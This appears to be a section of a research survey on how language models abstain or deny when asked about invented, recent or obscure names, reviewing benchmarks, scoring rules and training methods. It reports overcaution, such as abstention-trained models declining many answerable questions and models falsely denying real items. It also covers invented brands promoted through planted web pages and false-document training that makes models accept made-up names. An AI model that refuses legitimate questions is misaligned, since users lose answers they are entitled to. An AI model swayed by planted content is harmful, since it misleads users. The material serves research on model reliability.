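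Requiring several independent sources can help catch planted pages, which often come from one person or company, but a small shop may have only its own website, and the people who promote an invented brand can publish several pages that seem to confirm each other. Luo and Chen tested two consensus-based filters, which reduced recommendations of invented brands but also suppressed 52% to 79% of the legitimate ones. Ranking pages by credibility helped every model but removed only a sixth of the invented brands.

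## How can this ability be tested and trained?

Most tests of unanswerable questions score only whether a model abstains. Copper horse armor is real, but a model that replies "There is no such item" to a question about it can get the same mark as one that replies that it doesn't know the item. PhantomBench and HalluLens avoid this problem only because all the names in their questions are invented, so a denial is always true. Training a model to raise its abstention score doesn't reward one reply over the other.

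### What AbstentionBench measures

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total, and tests 20 models on them. It sorts the questions by six reasons for abstaining. Three are relevant to unknown names, and the table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B abstained for each.

| Reason to abstain | Abstained |
|---|---|
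| The question has a false premise | 53% |
| The model's knowledge is out of date | 95% |
| Nobody knows the answer | 79% |

A model can therefore be good at abstaining for one reason and poor at it for another. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the figure was 74% on a smaller sample of the same questions. The scoring also counts a rough answer as abstention if the model adds a disclaimer about its cutoff. One of the two datasets in this group consists of questions whose answers changed between October and December 2024, so it tests new facts about existing subjects more than new names.

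Another language model judged each reply, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether it was an abstention. Its instructions include the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", to which both "Leopards don't have wings" and a flat refusal to help would count as abstentions. Replies that point out a problem with the user's question also count, so a model that denied the existence of a real but recent product might be judged to have abstained. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of replies.

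AbstentionBench found that training models to reason made them abstain less. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on an average of 71% of the unanswerable questions, while s1.1, a reasoning model built from it, abstained on 43%. For Llama 3.3 70B and a reasoning model built from it, the figures were 66% and 46%. Both reasoning models answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the original models did. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

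Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers biases models towards answering. That may be part of the explanation, but the training stage that used such rewards lowered abstention by only one or two points in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, and caused little extra abstention on answerable questions.

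### Scoring denials separately

*DeclineCraft* labels each reply as an abstention, a denial or an attempted answer. Its 300 unanswerable questions are about things the *Minecraft* wiki first covered after March 2025. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives (the correct answer is 4), Gemma 4 31B replied that it would need to know whether the item existed. Qwen3 32B said it would give 0 points because it wasn't a recognised item, and Llama 3.3 70B said 8.

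Without access to any wiki pages, the 27 models admitted ignorance in 17% of cases on average and denied that the thing existed in 32%. A test that counted both as abstentions would have given them a score of about 50%. Giving the models the wiki's pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 raised admissions of ignorance to 56% and lowered denials to 14%, even though those pages didn't contain the answers.

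*DeclineCraft* also measures the effect of reasoning by comparing 13 models with it turned on and off, keeping everything else the same. When the models had no wiki pages, reasoning lowered the rate at which they admitted ignorance by 14 points on average, and they most often gave denials instead. The findings about reasoning changed when the researchers counted denials as abstentions, so a test that accepts any kind of abstention misses some of the harm that reasoning does.

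### Asking models for the reason

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes Known-Unknown Questions, an early dataset that records why questions have no definite answer. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 such questions and explained why each one had no definite answer. The reasons fall into six categories: the question may be about the future, an unsolved problem, a matter of opinion or a hypothetical situation, or it may be ambiguous or contain a false assumption. The researchers added 3,447 similar questions that do have answers.

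They then trained Llama 2 models to respond to the first group with "The question may be unknown because" and the reason, and to answer the second group. The table gives F1 scores for recognising unanswerable questions. F1 combines the share of these questions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1 before training | F1 after | Correct on answerable questions, before | After |
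|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.742 | 0.742 | 30% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.545 | 0.788 | 33% | 22% |
| GPT-4, not trained | 0.762 | – | 41% | – |

The larger Llama model overtook GPT-4 at spotting unanswerable questions, but its number of correct answers to answerable questions fell by a third. The smaller one lost almost as many correct answers and got no better at spotting unanswerable questions.

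These scores measure whether a model expressed uncertainty, not whether it gave the right reason. The researchers detected uncertainty by comparing replies with a list of phrases such as "The answer is unknown", so a correction like "Grass isn't purple" might not have counted. They did test the categories separately. Training on one category alone generally worked better for that category than training on all six, except for hypothetical questions.

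*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a possibility that the six reasons leave out, which is that the model hasn't learned something. Its test, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions and asks a model to answer, to reply that the question is flawed, or to reply that the question is beyond its abilities. If a model gets an answerable question wrong, it should have said that the question was beyond its abilities. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for questions that depend on knowledge.

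| Model | Question is flawed | Beyond the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 |

Models recognised flawed questions about equally well but differed greatly in how well they recognised their own limits. A low score in the last column can mean that a model wrongly blamed the question or that it confidently gave a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues found many cases of wrongly blamed questions. One question asked which joke somebody had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable.

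Denying that an obscure shop exists is the same kind of mistake. But UA-Bench can't show whether a model distinguishes all three causes, because it would count both recent and obscure names as beyond the model's abilities.

### A test for all three causes

Testing whether models can identify why they don't recognize a name would require matched groups of invented, recent and obscure names, the same groups needed to compare activations. Şenol and colleagues' questions could supply much of the material.

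The labels must be specific to each model, because a name that is recent or obscure for one may be familiar to another. To check that a name is obscure to a model, the tester can ask for several facts about it and drop the name if the model knows any. The facts should be hard to guess. In *DeclineCraft*, GPT-OSS 120B earned 20% of the marks on questions about things newer than its published cutoff, probably by applying older rules of the game. The tester should also leave out names from the months around a model's cutoff, since nobody can be sure which group they belong to.

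A *confusion table* of the results shows how often a model gives each cause for each group of names. Suppose we give two models 100 names from each group. Both abstain on 90 in every group and describe the other 10 as if the names were familiar. These invented figures show which cause each model gives when it abstains.

| Actual cause | A says invented | A says recent | A says obscure | B says invented | B says recent | B says obscure |
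|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 60 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Recent | 10 | 65 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure | 5 | 10 | 75 | 55 | 5 | 30 |

Models A and B both score 90% on a test of abstention. On a test that uses only invented names and rewards saying that they don't exist, B leads by 80 to 60. But A gives the right reason for 200 of its 270 abstentions (74%), compared with only 130 (48%) for B. B also says that 115 of the 200 real things don't exist, while A makes this mistake for 15.

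The difference matters more in ordinary use, where invented names are probably rarer than in the test. If 5% of the unknown names that users ask about are invented, 15% are recent and 80% are obscure, about 35% of the names that A labels as invented really are, compared with 7% for B.

Forcing a model to choose one cause would reward guessing, even though "I don't know it" is often the best reply. The test could instead ask for a probability for each cause and add up the squared errors. If a name is obscure and the model gives 0.1 for invented, 0.3 for recent and 0.6 for obscure, its penalty is 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.26. A model that gives 1 for invented gets the maximum penalty of 2, and one that gives each cause a third gets 0.67.

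The test should also come in two versions, one with no clues beyond the names and one with added clues such as a date or a street. In the first, if the names are well matched, a model can do no better than give each cause a probability that reflects how common it is. The improvement from the first version to the second would show how well the model uses clues, the part of the ability that training could plausibly change.

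A hundred names per group is enough to detect large differences between groups, but not small ones. A true rate of 60% would usually produce a measured rate between about 50% and 70%. With 400 names, the range is about 55% to 65%.

### Building "I don't know" examples

A question that one model can't answer may be easy for another, so no fixed list of questions can teach every model to abstain. Developers therefore test the model they are about to train. They ask it questions with known answers, say ten times each. If the model gets a question right nine times, they keep the correct answer in the training example. If it is never right, they replace the answer with "I don't know". They have to choose a cutoff for results in between. The model learns to guess if the cutoff is too low, and to withhold facts it could have recalled if it is too high.

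Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, *R-Tuning*, in 2023. They compared a model's answers with the correct ones, then trained it to say after each answer whether it was sure. This ability carried over to other tasks.

In 2024, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens when developers skip the check and train a model to answer questions about facts it hasn't learned. The model learned these facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided much of the damage. Fine-tuning a model on a list of recent facts is therefore a risky way to update it.

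Later methods raised abstention further, but often made models decline many answerable questions too. *DeclineCraft* tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain, with older wiki pages available. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model it was trained from, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. All three models abstained more often but were no better at distinguishing the questions they should decline from those they should answer.

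Most of this training also teaches models only one reply for abstaining. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) abstains with the exact words "I don't know", which makes scoring easy. It was tested on 8,220 prompts selected from AbstentionBench, including some with false premises and some involving outdated knowledge, but its abstention reply is the same for both.

To train a model to tell nonexistent, too recent and obscure names apart, developers would have to write a different reply for each kind, using information the model lacks, such as when something first appeared. They would also need new names for testing, because once a model has trained on an example about copper horse armor, that name is no longer unknown to it.

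Ren and colleagues showed that training on reasons can work, at least for a simpler distinction. They took maths problems and rewrote some to be too hard for the model and others to lack necessary information. Using 5,000 problems, they trained two small models with these rewards:

- 1 point for a correct answer or the correct reason for abstaining
- 0 points for wrongly replying that a problem was beyond the model's abilities
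- −1 point for a wrong answer or for wrongly blaming the problem

After training with a new method, Qwen3-8B's score for recognising its own limits on knowledge questions rose from 35.6 to 54.1, and its score for flawed questions rose from 60.8 to 71.2. It answered about as many questions correctly as before. These gains are encouraging because the training used only maths. In a smaller model, ordinary training on answerable problems lowered the score for recognising its own limits from 7.6 to 1.7, while the new method raised it to 20.7.

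The same rewards would suit unknown names. A model would lose a point for saying that a real shop was invented, but not for saying that it didn't know an invented one.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else rewards guessing, because even a tiny chance of being right is worth more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still gets zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

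p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when t is 0.75 but abstain when it is 0.9.

For unknown names, the test should treat "That doesn't exist" as an answer that can be wrong. If only denials are counted and t is 0.5, model A in the earlier example scores 60 − 15 = 45, and model B scores 80 − 115 = −35. If t is 0.9, A scores −75 and B scores −955, so both would score higher if they never denied that a name exists. The score for denials also depends on the share of invented names, so the test should use a realistic share or weight the results to match it.

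### Does fixing one error cause the other?

Training a model to reject questions about invented things may also teach it to deny that recent things exist, while training it to accept news from after its cutoff may lead it to accept invented things as real. Both effects are plausible because the model has learned nothing about either kind of name. No published study seems to have tested either effect directly, but there is related evidence for both.

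The best evidence on denial comes from Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*. Tülu 3's training data include about 250 examples that reject the premise of questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also rejected true premises in questions with the same format. One answer stated that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. These false rejections became rarer when the researchers trained models on fewer of the examples or added questions with true premises. In every case, the models still rejected over 90% of the false premises.

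A few hundred one-sided examples can teach a model to deny things, and balancing them can reduce the problem with little downside. But the lightning rod is famous, so the model had every chance to learn about it. With a recent event, the model would have no facts to counter the habit of denial, so the effect could be stronger. It could also be weaker if the habit depends on the wording of the question, as the example suggests.

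Training a model to abstain, rather than to reject premises, doesn't have to cause denials. Trust-Align 3B admitted ignorance on 89% of the new *Minecraft* questions, so at most 11% of its replies were denials.

Training on false documents made models much more likely to call unrelated invented names real. Nutter and colleagues also found this in a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, where the gap between average scores for real and made-up names shrank from 78 to 23 points. The gap shrank only to 66 points when changes were transferred from the base model.

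The damage was also smaller when the documents had tags. In one of Nutter and colleagues' Qwen3-14B models, putting a tag before each training document cut the average score for invented names from 59% to 28%, although the model then showed less of the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document stating its false fact. This model's average score for invented names was 12%, compared with 34% for the models trained on a single false fact without a tag.

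Some of those false facts were about events after the model's cutoff, so this is the closest thing to a test of whether accepting later events makes a model credulous, though it is a loose one because most of the training taught the model to accept other kinds of falsehoods. Training on true reports of recent events might do less harm. If labels help for the reason they seem to, developers could train a model to accept later events only when the prompt gives a later date or a source.

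There is also some evidence that training a model to abstain for one reason doesn't teach it to abstain for another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes an image-reading model that was trained to reject false questions about valid images. It did not learn to decline valid questions about invalid images, and its error rate on those rose from 45% to 74%. The researchers trained only one model this way. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, included both reasons in the training, and Qwen3-8B improved at both.

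To test for a trade-off directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to reject invented names, a second to accept events after its cutoff, and a third to do both, while leaving a fourth without either training. All four would then take the three-cause test with new names. If the first copy denied recent things more often than the fourth, or the second accepted invented ones more often, then training against one error can worsen the other. The third copy would show whether training on both can avoid this.
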